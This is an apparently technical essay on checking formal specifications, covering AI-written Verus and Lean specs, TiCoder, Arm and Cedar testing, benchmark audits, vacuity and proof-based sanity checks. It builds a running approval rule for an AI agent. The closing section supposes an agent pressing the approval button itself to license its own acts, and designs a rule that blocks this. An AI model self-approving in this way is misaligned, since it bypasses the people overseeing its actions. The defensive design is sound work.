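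A specification passes only if it gets every test right:

| Model | Passes all tests | Passes the tests it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The right-hand column shows what the results would have been if the tests had included no invalid inputs or wrong outputs. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored almost as well as the leader, but nearly a fifth of its specifications accept every correct case and at least one wrong one. The three sample tests that the agents could run on their drafts were all cases a specification should accept, so those tests could not reveal this fault.

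Specifications seem to be harder for these models to write than programs. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems that have only one right output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The model solved 153 of them in Python, so most of its faulty specifications did not come from misunderstanding the problem. Verus is also a much less common language than Python, which partly explains the low scores of the last three models in the table. In several groups of tests, most of their failures were specifications that did not compile. All six models now have successors, and the problems are self-contained contest exercises, described much more carefully than most software.

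### Asking the user about disputed examples

Contest organisers supply the right answers on Codeforces. For new software, usually only the user knows them, and it would be tedious to ask about hundreds of examples. TiCoder, which dates from 2022, was an early attempt to pick the few questions worth asking. The user describes a function in English, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and prefers the tests on which the candidates disagree most evenly:

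```
score of a test = (smaller of the two groups) / (larger of the two groups)
```

TiCoder scores each test by how evenly it splits the candidates into those that pass and those that fail. A test that splits five candidates two against three scores 2/3, and a test that they all pass scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score. The user says whether it is right, wrong or about an input for which the function has no defined result, and TiCoder discards the candidates that are inconsistent with the answer.

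Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the example of a function that checks for "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". This description doesn't settle whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc", and the candidate programs differ on it, but the user can resolve the question with one answer. The tests the user approves also form a small partial specification, which can be used to check later versions of the program.

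In their study, 15 programmers each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five programs, four faulty ones written by a language model and a correct one from the exercise collection. Participants had to pick the correct program or say that there was none. One assistant showed all five programs, and its users were right 40% of the time. Another first showed two tests and asked whether each was right, and its users were right 84% of the time. They also reported a much lower mental load and took no longer. Lahiri later described the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia. The researchers had also chosen the tests so that a correct answer always removed one or two faulty programs, and real tests will not always be that helpful.

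A third assistant left the expected output blank and asked participants to fill it in. They were right 64% of the time, which is not a statistically significant improvement on 40%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the list [1, 2, 4, 6] with the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. TiCoder then discards every correct program, because none of them returns 3.

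The larger experiments avoided this problem by simulating a user who is never wrong. TiCoder's first choice was correct more often after five questions, by an average of about 46 percentage points across four models and two sets of Python exercises. An earlier paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), reported that the first question contained a test matching the user's intent for 61% of the exercises in one set and 73% in the other.

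Later work has mostly aimed for fuller specifications and fewer questions. Lahiri describes Auto-Verus, a proof-generation system that uses soundness and completeness scores to filter AI-written specifications for its training data. Another system, 3DGen, uses AI agents to turn the English standards for network protocols into formal descriptions of message formats, improves these with automatically generated tests, and compiles them into verified code. It has covered 20 formats. Lahiri considers the user's side largely unexplored, and would like tools that explain formal properties in plain language and give a confidence level. He also says that generating enough candidate programs to find the disputed examples takes a lot of computation for anything much larger than a single function.

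### Comparing a specification with a system that already exists

When people specify something that already exists, such as a processor, they can run it to get as many examples as they like. Verifying a compiler or operating system requires a formal statement of what each machine instruction does.

Reid (2016), in *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture*, describes a five-year project to turn the manuals of the processor designer Arm into specifications that a computer can run. The manuals had more than 6,000 pages, with over 50,000 lines of "pseudocode", a program-like notation meant for human readers. The team worked out consistent rules for the notation and built tools to check and execute it. They had to change about 12% of the lines to make the pseudocode obey the rules. Reid calls these errors low-grade and thinks few would have confused a reader.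 Gaps in the pseudocode were more serious. In some places a comment stood in for the actual steps, and writing the steps out often uncovered awkward cases. The basic cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving on to the next was described only in English, in passages scattered over the manual.

The team then compared the specification with what Arm had already built from the manual, including its simulators, its processors and the conformance suite it uses to approve new processor designs. According to slides from ARM Research (2016), the suite had 11,000 tests for the v8-A architecture alone. The team ran billions of instructions in simulation and used a model checker to compare the specification with the circuit designs of five processors then in development. They found bugs in the test suites, the simulators and the processors as well as in the specification. They corrected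 the master copy of the specification, from which Arm also generates the manual, so readers of the manual got the corrections too.

People outside a chip's manufacturer can also test a formal model against finished chips. Campbell and Stark (2016), in work for the REMS research programme, ran randomly chosen instructions on a formal model of a small Arm processor and on real chips from several manufacturers.

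The choice of examples matters as much here as for sorting. *InSPECtor* (2026) lists faults in processor descriptions written in SLEIGH, the language that the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra uses for them. In several Arm instructions, the description combined two values with "or" where the processor uses "exclusive or". These operations give the same result unless both values have a 1 in the same position, so a test with a zero in either value would have passed. Another description shifted the bits of a number when it should have rotated them, and the results differ only if a 1 drops off the end.

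Amazon built Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application, side by side with its specification. A request succeeds if at least one "permit" rule applies to it and no "forbid" rule does. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar* that the team wrote a short model in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and treated it as the specification. The production code, in Rust, is about nine times as long. Every day, a program runs the model and the production code on the same randomly generated rules, data and requests, usually millions of them, and reports any difference in the results.

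These comparisons found 10 bugs. Tests of the Rust code alone found another 11, and the team found 4 more while writing proofs about the model. The team's list of the 10 makes it possible to see how often the specification was to blame:

| What the list reports | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The production code was wrong | 2 | It rejected certain legitimate rules |
| The model was wrong | 1 | It rejected "::", a valid internet address |
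| The two differed, with no verdict on which was wrong | 7 | The code allowed octal numbers in internet addresses and the model did not |

Two of the seven were different names for the same function. At least one was a real fault in the production code, which the team traced to an outside package for reading internet addresses and eventually replaced with its own. Another concerned the size of a string, which the model and the code measured in different units. The possible units were bytes, code points (the numbered units of the Unicode standard) and the characters a reader sees. The letter é, stored as an e followed by an accent, is three bytes, two code points and one visible character. Neither program was wrong, because nobody had decided what "size" should mean. The team dropped the feature after concluding that it would confuse users more than it helped them.

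Comparison misses a bug if no generated input triggers it. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their testing missed, including a mistake in how the Rust code decided whether a user belonged to a group.

### Where the right answers come from

The source of expected answers in a test, called an oracle, can itself be wrong, so a mismatch shows only that either the specification or the example is at fault. Three of the specifications that Lahiri checked were labelled "strong" but failed on supposedly correct outputs, in each case because somebody had copied the example incorrectly. One example gave the cube of 5 as 25. Agarwal and colleagues also had to convert their examples into another format. To catch such errors, they converted each example back and kept it only if it matched the original exactly.

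Lahiri argues that the only real oracle for a specification is the user. But TiCoder's users gave wrong answers when they had to work them out. An existing system is more consistent than a user and may contain knowledge that nobody wrote down. Heimdahl's flight guidance product already handled the two exceptions to the heading switch rule that the English requirements left out. However, a system shows only what it does, which may not be what it should do. Slides from ARM Research describe Arm's specification as "correct by definition", and then raise the question of whether it matches the behaviour of all Arm processors. Arm can settle such a conflict because it owns the definition. An engineer who specifies somebody else's software by copying its behaviour also copies its bugs into the specification.

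If the examples contain the same mistake as the specification, there is no mismatch to investigate. Reid calls this common-mode failure, and it was his reason for comparing the Arm specification with so many different things. The danger is greatest when one author produces both the examples and the specification. One of Lahiri's exercises is to remove duplicates from a list. The person who set it wanted [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] to become [1, 3, 4], with both 2s removed, but GPT-4 wrote a specification that keeps one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. The human examples exposed the misreading. If GPT-4 had written the examples too, they would probably have contained [1, 2, 3, 4], and the specification would have passed. TiCoder has a similar limitation. If every candidate program reflects the same misreading of the request, no test distinguishes between them, and the user never gets the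 question.

AI review doesn't remove the problem, at least when a model reviews its own work. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that had failed the hidden tests, and it approved 49 of them.

Version 3 of the approval rule has a fault of this kind. It classified all five test logs correctly, but the engineer who wrote the formula also chose the logs, and thought of revocations only as cancelling waiting approvals. Suppose the company already runs such an agent, and the engineer replays its old logs. One of them reads "approve(*a*), do(*a*), revoke(*a*)", because a person changed their mind just after the agent acted. Version 3 rejects this log because the performance and the revocation together outnumber the one approval, yet nobody did anything wrong. A revocation should count only if there is an unused approval for it to cancel.

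But the engineer can't loosen the rule until it accepts every old log, because the old software may sometimes have let the agent act after a person had withdrawn approval. In that case, the logs also contain "approve(*a*), revoke(*a*), do(*a*)", which Version 3 correctly rejects.

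## Searching for counterexamples automatically

The engineer found the fault in Version 3 because an old log happened to contain a late revocation. Animation and lists of examples both depend on somebody trying the right case. An engineer can automate part of that work by stating a claim about all cases and having a tool search for one that breaks it. Programmers call this property-based testing when the tool picks its cases at random. QuickCheck, a Haskell tool, introduced the technique in 2000, and nearly every modern programming language now has a similar tool.

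### Testing a claim about withdrawal

For the approval rule, the engineer might claim that if the rule accepts a log in which the agent performs some act, it should reject the same log with a revocation of that act inserted just before it. Version 2 ignores revocations, so a working test of this claim ought to catch the error.

The tool needs a generator, a small program that produces random inputs. Here it picks a length and fills each place in the log with one of six events: approve, revoke or do, for act *a* or act *b*. If Version 2 rejects the resulting log, or the log contains no performance, the claim does not apply and the tool moves on to the next log. Otherwise it inserts the revocation and checks the new log against Version 2. Suppose the generator produces this:

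```
approve(b), approve(a), do(b), do(a)
```

Version 2 accepts this log. It also accepts the log with revoke(*a*) inserted before do(*a*), so the claim has failed.

A failing case from a random generator usually contains irrelevant events, so the tool now shrinks it. It deletes one event at a time and keeps the deletion if the claim still fails. If it deletes approve(*b*), the agent performs *b* without approval, and Version 2 rejects the log even before the revocation is inserted. The claim no longer applies, so the tool puts the event back. It can delete do(*b*), and then approve(*b*) as well. This leaves "approve(*a*), do(*a*)", and the tool can delete neither event. With the revocation inserted, the engineer sees "approve(*a*), revoke(*a*), do(*a*)", the smallest log that shows the fault.

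Version 3 rejects that log, but the same claim fails on a longer one: "approve(*a*), approve(*a*), revoke(*a*), do(*a*)". Version 3 sets one revocation and one performance against two approvals and finds nothing wrong. Whether this is a fault depends on what withdrawing approval means. Someone who approved two identical payments may want to cancel just one of them. But someone who pressed the button twice by accident and then withdrew approval would not expect a payment to go out. The engineer chooses the safer reading, on which a revocation cancels every unused approval of the act, and writes Version 4 as a balance for each act:

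```
at the start:  balance(a) is 0 for every act a
approve(a):    balance(a) goes up by 1
revoke(a):     balance(a) becomes 0
do(a):         allowed only if balance(a) is at least 1;
               balance(a) then goes down by 1
```

Version 4 accepts "approve(*a*), do(*a*), revoke(*a*)", the old log that Version 3 wrongly rejected, because the revocation resets a balance that is already 0. The claim about withdrawal holds for every log, since an inserted revoke(*a*) always leaves a balance of 0 for the performance that follows. Of the 27 logs of three events with a single act, Version 4 accepts 12. Version 2 accepts the same 12 and also "approve(*a*), revoke(*a*), do(*a*)".

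### Trying every small case

Instead of relying on chance, the engineer could have found the fault in Version 2 with a tool that tried every short log. With a single act, there are only 12 logs of one or two events, and one of them, "approve(*a*), do(*a*)", exposes the fault.

Some counterexample finders, such as Nitpick for the proof assistant Isabelle, search small cases systematically. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), Nitpick translates a statement into relations among finitely many objects and passes the result to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true.

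Suppose someone claims that if trust passes along, then it is always mutual. Trust passes along if A trusts C whenever A trusts B and B trusts C. In a world with one person, the only question is whether that person trusts themselves, and trust is mutual either way. With two people there are four yes-or-no questions about who trusts whom, which gives 16 possible worlds. The solver looks for a world where trust passes along but is not mutual, and finds one where the first person trusts the second and there is no other trust. With five people there would be 25 questions and more than 33 million worlds, though a solver can rule out many of them at once.

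Two people were enough because the claim only mentions three people at a time, and its conclusion only two. Most conditions in specifications also mention only a few objects, and if they fail, they tend to fail for some small set of objects. Developers of such tools call this expectation the small scope hypothesis. It is a generalisation from experience and has exceptions. For example, *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a checker that tries integers from −10 to 10. It would find no counterexample to the claim that the formula always gives a prime.

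### Lean specifications that people had already checked

Feng and Sergey (May 2026) searched automatically for counterexamples to Lean specifications and reported the results in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*. They wanted a lightweight check for specifications written by AI, but they first tried it on human-written reference specifications from two benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. Each benchmark pairs programming problems in English with Lean specifications that serve as the right answers. *Verina* (2025) reports that people inspected and revised every problem by hand, and that the reference specifications agree with extensive tests.

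Feng and Sergey took an input with its correct output and ran three checks on the specification. The precondition must allow the input, the postcondition must accept the correct output, and the postcondition must reject every other output. The third check generalizes Lahiri's completeness test, and a tool called Plausible searches for a counterexample to it. Random outputs were seldom useful, because the wrong outputs that a specification accepts usually resemble the correct one. The tool therefore also makes small changes to the correct output, much as Lahiri's script did.

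The search flagged 13 of 188 specifications in VERINA and 18 of 104 in CLEVER, about 10% overall. CLEVER has 161 specifications, but the other 57 did not convert cleanly into the form the tool needed. Nearly all the flagged specifications were too weak, but one of the 18 in CLEVER was correct and the fault was in the reference program. Both benchmarks' authors acknowledged the reports.

One specification in VERINA describes a function that returns the last position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. The postcondition has two parts. If the result is 0 or more, the element at that position must equal the number, and no later element may. If the result is −1, the number must not occur in the list. The tool found that, for an empty list and the number 0, the specification accepts 0 as well as −1. An empty list has no position 0, but Lean's lookup returns a default value,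 here 0, instead of an error, and 0 is the number sought. The specification also accepts −2 for any list, since neither part applies to that result. Requiring the result to lie between −1 and the list's last position fixes both faults.

A problem in CLEVER asks for a number in binary with "db" at each end, so that 32 becomes "db100000db". The specification converts each character into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". These codes are natural numbers, and Lean gives 0 when subtracting natural numbers would produce a negative result, so 2 − 3 = 0. The code for "/" is one less than the code for "0", so "/" also counts as the digit 0, and the specification accepts "db/db" for the input 0. A generator of random strings would practically never produce one that begins and ends with "db", but changing one character at a time in the correct output, "db0db", exposes the fault almost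 at once.

The whole search took less than a day on a laptop. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, compared the search with a slower method, in which a language model wrote its own specification for each VERINA problem and an AI prover tried to show that it was equivalent to the reference. The tests found 13 faults in 9 minutes. The proofs took about 8 hours and helped the team raise the total to 16.

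In the same comparison, Feng and colleagues judged three of the 188 AI-written specifications to be wrong and two others stricter than the problem required, a lower rate of faults than they found in the human-written references. They were judging their own system, so the comparison needs some caution. Property-based testing had already removed two faulty specifications that an AI reviewer had approved. It missed the three wrong ones because they went wrong only in unusual cases that none of the example inputs and outputs covered. The language model had written both the examples and the specifications, so this is an instance of Reid's common-mode failure.

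Testing also missed most of what was wrong with CLEVER. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI systems write specifications for all 161 problems and try to prove them equivalent to the references. Where a proof failed, the system had to explain the difference. The researchers concluded that 80 of the references were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted all 80 findings.

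Part of the gap between 18 and 80 comes from the 57 specifications that Feng and Sergey could not test. But Sosso and colleagues also found kinds of fault that tests with a few examples easily miss. In 15 problems, the specification used "*P* and *Q*" where it should have used "if *P*, then *Q*". For example, a specification for the largest element of a list might require that the list is not empty *and* that the result is the largest element. It would then reject every result for an empty list, so no program could meet it. The check on correct outputs would reveal this only if the examples included an empty list.

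### Two audits of mathematical benchmarks

Other Lean benchmarks consist of mathematical problems, mostly from competitions and textbooks, that an AI system has to prove. A formal statement that does not match its English problem is called a misformalization. In an audit presented in 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five of these benchmarks, including corrected versions and copies made by other groups, for a total of 13 collections with about 10,000 problems. They ran several kinds of automatic check, which produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with a certificate, meaning evidence that a machine can check.

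The first method looks for counterexamples by trying small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10 and short lists. It reports any that satisfy a theorem's conditions but not its conclusion. One such case shows that the theorem is false as written.

The second method looks for vacuous theorems by trying to prove that their conditions contradict each other. An early version of the benchmark CombiBench contained such a theorem. The problem concerned an endless repeating sequence of letters and its shortest period *N*, and the formal statement required that no number below *N* be a period. But 0 is a period of every sequence in Lean, since shifting a sequence by zero places changes nothing. No sequence could meet the condition, so a prover could derive the conclusion, or anything else, in a few lines. Applying the requirement only to numbers greater than 0 would have fixed the statement.

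Further checks concern Lean's number conventions. Lean returns a value for every operation, even when ordinary mathematics defines none or the number type cannot represent the result. Dividing by zero gives 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers. One of the problems asks on which day *t*, from 1 to 6, the quantity *t*² − 12*t* + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version used natural numbers, so 4 − 24 became 0 and the total became 180. The total is also 180 on the other five days, so the formal statement, which gives day 2 as the answer, is false.

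The checker reports a subtraction of natural numbers unless it can prove that the second number is no larger than the first, and a division unless it can prove that the divisor is not zero. Many of these warnings are harmless. In one of the benchmarks, ProverBench, a language model reviewed 427 warnings in context and kept 277. On a small set that the researchers had labelled by hand, the best model was correct about 83% of the time.

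Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that, for this reason and others, the counts are not error rates. They counted each version of a benchmark separately. Two of the seven versions of the benchmark miniF2F contain the same statements, divided up differently, so the same 74 findings appear twice in the total. Of the 398 certified findings, only 79 are counterexamples, while 199 come from ProverBench and flag axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The checkers also cannot recognise a theorem that is true but about the wrong thing, so the real number of faulty statements could be higher than any of these figures.

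*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) gives some idea of how much higher. They checked all 488 problems in miniF2F by hand and found that the formal and English statements differed for more than half of them. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, but only 16 problems had been impossible to prove. Many of the others were simpler than the original. For instance, one Olympiad problem defines a function *f* and asks for the value of *f*(4, 1981), but the Lean statement requires only a proof of a formula that relates each value of *f*(4, *y*) to the next. An automatic search finds no error because the formula is true and its conditions are consistent, though a person who reads both statements can see that the question has changed.

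The human audit also missed errors. Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions of miniF2F, which they described as fully verified. Ammanamanchi and colleagues later ran checkers that found counterexamples to three statements in each.

Flawed statements also distort the scores of AI systems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 statements with certified faults, and neither could prove any of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 and the other 2. Simplified statements, by contrast, make the provers look better than they are.

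### Where the search fails

A random search is of little use if few inputs meet the conditions of the claim. The generator for the approval rule chose between two acts. If it had chosen from a thousand, a random log of two events would have been "approve" followed by "do" for the same act only once in 9,000 tries. With a single act, the chance is one in nine. A tool can discard almost every log and still report that it found no counterexample, so it is worth checking how many inputs met the conditions.

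Preconditions in real systems code can be much harder to satisfy. Aamer, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Specify-Test-Debug-Prove*, specified the memory allocator of pKVM, the software that isolates virtual machines from the rest of an Android device. The allocator keeps its records in a chain in which each record points to the next and the previous one, and their sizes have to fit together. Random data would almost never form such a chain, so the researchers built a tool that uses a constraint solver to construct inputs that satisfy the precondition. Testing quickly found many faults in their draft specifications and four bugs in the production code. They first improved the specification using ordinary test runs, and they advise against starting with generated inputs, because an incomplete precondition allows inputs that could never occur, and each one may cause a false alarm.

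The claim being tested can also be wrong. Feng and Sergey's third check assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, but some tasks allow many, such as dividing a list into small and large numbers in any order. A correct specification would accept all of them, so the check would report it as too weak. For such tasks, Feng and Sergey suggest a looser check that only requires any two accepted outputs to be equivalent in a sense the user defines.

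Some claims have no finite counterexample, so a search through finite logs can't refute them. Suppose the engineer claims that the agent eventually performs every act that a person approves and does not withdraw. However long the log is, the agent might still perform the act after it ends. Claims that something exists are also hard to refute, because the search must rule out every candidate. Feng and Sergey could often do this, because the object was usually a position in a list and the tool could try every position.

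A tool also cannot test a claim that nobody has stated. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) describe writing properties as the main challenge of property-based testing, partly because it takes abstract reasoning that many programmers are not used to. Version 4 satisfies the claim about withdrawal for every possible log, but it also allows the agent to pay a supplier based on an approval that somebody gave a year ago and forgot. The log records the order of events but not their times, so the engineer could not state a claim about old approvals without first changing what the log contains.

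## Proving facts that ought to follow

A random search checks the claim about withdrawal on some logs, whereas a proof establishes it for all of them. For Version 4, the proof only needs the fact that a revocation leaves a balance of 0. A sanity lemma is a fact that ought to follow from a correct specification and is proved as a check on it. An engineer can write the proof before there is any software to verify, because it doesn't concern any program.

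### What the lemmas rule out

Sanity lemmas come in four main kinds, which sorting illustrates:

| Claim | Example for sorting | What a proof rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Something meets the specification | [1, 2] is an acceptable result for [2, 1] | Conditions that nothing can satisfy |
| An expected consequence holds | Sorting a list that is already in order leaves it unchanged | Any fault that would break this consequence |
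| The specification rejects a known bad case | [] is not an acceptable result for [2, 1] | That one mistake |
| Two definitions agree | Repeatedly taking out the smallest remaining number gives the same result | Any fault that only one of the definitions has |

The lemma that sorting leaves an already ordered list unchanged covers infinitely many inputs, and it does not follow from two of the faulty sorting specifications. The one that only requires ascending order allows [1, 2] to become the empty list. The one that compares the input and output as ordinary sets allows [1, 1, 2] to become [1, 2, 2].

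Proving that two definitions agree usually takes the most work, but it can expose differences that nobody thought to look for. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a textbook exercise about perfect sets in the benchmark ProofNet. A perfect set is a closed set with no isolated points. Lean's mathematical library did not define the term when ProofNet came out, so the benchmark defined it as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. A later version uses the library's definition. On paper, mathematicians move freely between the two definitions, but in Lean, swapping them requires a proof that they are equivalent. The proof is worth attempting because "cluster point" has more than one meaning. In Lean's library, every point of a set is a cluster point of that set. Under that meaning, a single-point set would meet the older definition, although it is not perfect.

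### Spec-testing proofs

The smallest sanity lemmas concern one input and one output. Goldweber and colleagues call them spec-testing proofs and model them on unit tests, with which programmers check a program on a single case. In the following example, *SortSpec* stands for the postcondition of a sorting specification, and the exclamation mark means "not":

```
lemma RejectsMissingElement(input: seq<int>, sorted: seq<int>)
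  requires input == [42, 1, 500]
  requires sorted == [42, 500]
  ensures !SortSpec(input, sorted)
{ }
```

The lemma states that the specification rejects an output that is missing the 1. This is true for the full specification, because the input and output have different elements. Dafny fails to prove the lemma for the specification that only requires ascending order, where it is false because 42 is less than 500.

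But Dafny may also fail to prove a true lemma until the engineer adds a hint, such as a line pointing out that 1 occurs in the input and not in the output. Goldweber and colleagues advise engineers to try the opposite claim before spending time on hints. Here that means deleting the exclamation mark. With the weak specification, Dafny then succeeds, which proves that the specification accepts the bad output. The two attempts can come out in four ways:

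| Dafny proves the lemma | Dafny proves the opposite | What the engineer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The specification rejects the bad output |
| No | Yes | The specification accepts it |
| No | No | The proof needs a hint |
| Yes | Yes | The lemma's own conditions contradict each other |

The last case could arise if the engineer mistakenly requires the same input to equal two different lists. Any conclusion follows from that contradiction, so the test would pass for any specification.

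This method works best for single cases, because the specification either accepts a given output or rejects it. The weak specification accepts [42, 500] but rejects [500, 42], so a lemma that it accepts every two-element output would be false, and so would a lemma that it rejects every one. Dafny would fail to prove either, however many hints it got.

Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of these proofs for short specifications, many with deliberate faults. Only 21 needed hints, averaging 1.7 lines each. A good set of tests includes both outputs the specification should accept and outputs it should reject, since neither kind alone exposed every fault in their sorting specifications. They also used the method on larger verified systems, including a blockchain protocol in which three faults had masked one another.

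### Vacuous passes in hardware checking

Chip designers use model checkers to test properties such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant." A design in which no request ever occurs passes this check vacuously. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa wrote that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

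In 2001, Beer and colleagues gave a definition of vacuity that a tool can apply. A property is vacuous for a given system if some part of the property can be replaced with any other formula without changing the result. In the example, the tool can replace "a grant" with something impossible. The property becomes "every request is eventually followed by something impossible", which holds only if there are no requests. If the design still passes, the original pass was vacuous. The tool doesn't need to try other replacements, because a design that passes with an impossible one will pass with anything.

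The 20% figure looks more like a rule of thumb than a count, and it comes from one laboratory's early runs, when faults are most likely. A later paper, *Vacuity in practice* by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies finding that the people checking a system do not regard every vacuity as a problem. For instance, a property about an optional feature may pass vacuously because the designers have switched that feature off. Some detection methods are also slow, so users can wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

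Beer's definition of vacuity applies only when there is a system to check the property against. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* deals with the earlier stage, when there is only a specification and it is less clear what vacuity should mean.

Hand-written software checks often have no such tool. *Bounded Loops* (2026) is about harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent and decide when its work is done. A harness typically requires the agent's work to pass a command or set of tests, and nothing automatically detects whether that check ruled anything out. *Bounded Loops* proposes borrowing the idea of such detection from hardware checking but does not attempt it.

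### WebAssembly's type system

A sanity lemma can also be a major theorem. WebAssembly is a low-level language that web browsers run. Its official specification describes each instruction in English and with a formal rule. It also has typing rules, which a browser checks a program against before running it. One of these rules lets a program add two whole numbers but not a whole number and a fraction.

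The group claimed that the type system was sound. This means that two properties hold:

- **Preservation:** if a program passes the type check and runs for one step, what remains of it passes with the same type.
- **Progress:** a program that passes the type check has either finished, stopped with an error called a trap, or can take another step.

Progress and preservation together guarantee that a program that passes type checking never gets stuck in a state for which the specification has no rule. Nobody had published a proof of these properties for WebAssembly when Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, translated the rules into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle and tried to write one. The specification took about 700 lines, and the whole development about 11,000.

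The attempt exposed several errors, including these:

- A trap, caused for instance by dividing by zero, should pass outwards through every surrounding function and end the program. The draft rules sometimes left it stuck on the way.
- The typing rule for "return" accepted a return outside any function, which the designers had meant to forbid.
- Programs can call functions supplied by the browser, which must leave certain things alone. The stated restrictions were too weak, so a browser function could obey them all and still make a correctly typed program crash.

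The designers corrected all three. Watt had found the trap error while trying to prove progress, and the group adopted the correction he suggested. They completely rewrote the section on browser functions.

The progress property also needed correcting, because the draft's version had a trivial counterexample, according to Watt's slides *Mechanising WebAssembly*. A proof can therefore fail because the lemma is wrong, and not only because the specification is wrong or the proof is incomplete.

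Specialists had written all of these faulty rules in formal notation and claimed they were sound, which is strong evidence that attempting the proof finds errors that careful authors miss. But soundness only concerns whether the typing rules agree with the rules for running programs. If the rule for "add" had mistakenly described subtraction, the proof would still have succeeded, because both operations take two numbers and return one. A test with a known answer would catch this mistake, and Watt also ran his formal version on the official test suite.

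### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Lean checks only that a proof is valid, so someone who trusts Lean can skip the proof and read just the theorem and its definitions. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because anyone who knows arithmetic can understand the statement. The theorem at the centre of the Liquid Tensor Experiment is much harder to state. The mathematicians Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen had proved it, and Scholze asked for a computer check, partly because he had struggled to keep all the objects in the proof in his head. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists, led by Commelin and Topaz, completed the check in July 2022. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) describes how the team worked.

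The theorem states that certain groups (collections of things that can be added and subtracted), called Ext groups, are zero. After finishing, the team joked that they might have accidentally defined Ext to be zero in every case, which would have made the theorem trivially true. So they added a folder of small examples about each definition. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains these examples for mathematicians with little experience of Lean.

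For Ext, the team calculated a textbook example. Ext¹(A, B) records the ways to build a larger group out of A and B. If both are the group of remainders after division by 2, there are two ways. One gives pairs of such remainders, and the other the remainders after division by 4. Ext¹ should therefore have two elements, and the team proved the general version, with *n* in place of 2. That result rules out a definition that always gives zero. The calculation uses ordinary groups, while the theorem concerns condensed groups, which are more elaborate. But the team also proved a property that characterises Ext in any setting of the relevant type, including condensed groups.

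The other examples cover the rest of the statement:

- The theorem is about every "*p*-Banach space", so it would be vacuous if there were none. The team gave an example, a space of infinite sequences.
- They proved that Lean's real numbers form an ordered number system without gaps, and that any other such system matches them in exactly one way. A reader can rely on this without knowing how Lean constructs the real numbers.
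- The theorem also refers to a space of measures, which the team had built in an unusual way. They defined the space again in a form close to the textbooks and proved that the two match.

Some of the examples have a one-word proof because they are true by definition, but they are still useful because they show the reader what the definition is. An automatic filter might remove them. *P³* (2026) describes a pipeline for building a set of Lean programming tasks, in which a language model rejects specifications that have trivial proofs or do not depend on the functions to be written. That makes sense when the specification is supposed to constrain a program, but the same rule would remove some good sanity lemmas.

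Commelin and Topaz describe matching formal to informal mathematics as abductive reasoning, which looks for the best explanation of the evidence. Each example that comes out as expected makes a mistaken definition less plausible, but none proves that the definitions are right. The people who wrote the examples had also written the definitions. They say the examples helped convince them, and they invite sceptical readers to write more. Formal Conjectures, a collection of unsolved problems stated in Lean, uses test lemmas for a similar purpose.

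### Who issued the approval?

All four versions of the approval rule assume that an approve event appears in the log only when a person actually approved. Suppose the engineer learns that the agent uses the same web pages as the staff and can press the approval button itself. The assumption is then false, so the log needs to record who issued each event, as in approve(person, *a*) or approve(agent, *a*). Version 4 ignores the issuer. The engineer can now state a lemma that made no sense before, that events issued by the agent alone never license an act:

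```
for every log that the rule permits:
  if the agent issued every event in the log,
  then the log contains no do event
```

The lemma fails for Version 4. When the agent issues approve(agent, *a*), the balance goes up to 1, and the agent may then perform *a*. Version 5 counts only approvals by a person:

```
at the start:        balance(a) is 0 for every act a
approve(person, a):  balance(a) goes up by 1
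approve(agent, a):   balance(a) stays the same
revoke(anyone, a):   balance(a) becomes 0
do(agent, a):        allowed only if balance(a) is at least 1;
                     balance(a) then goes down by 1
```

The lemma now has a short proof. Every balance starts at 0, and only a person's approval can raise it. If the agent issues every event, no balance ever reaches 1, so the agent can never act.

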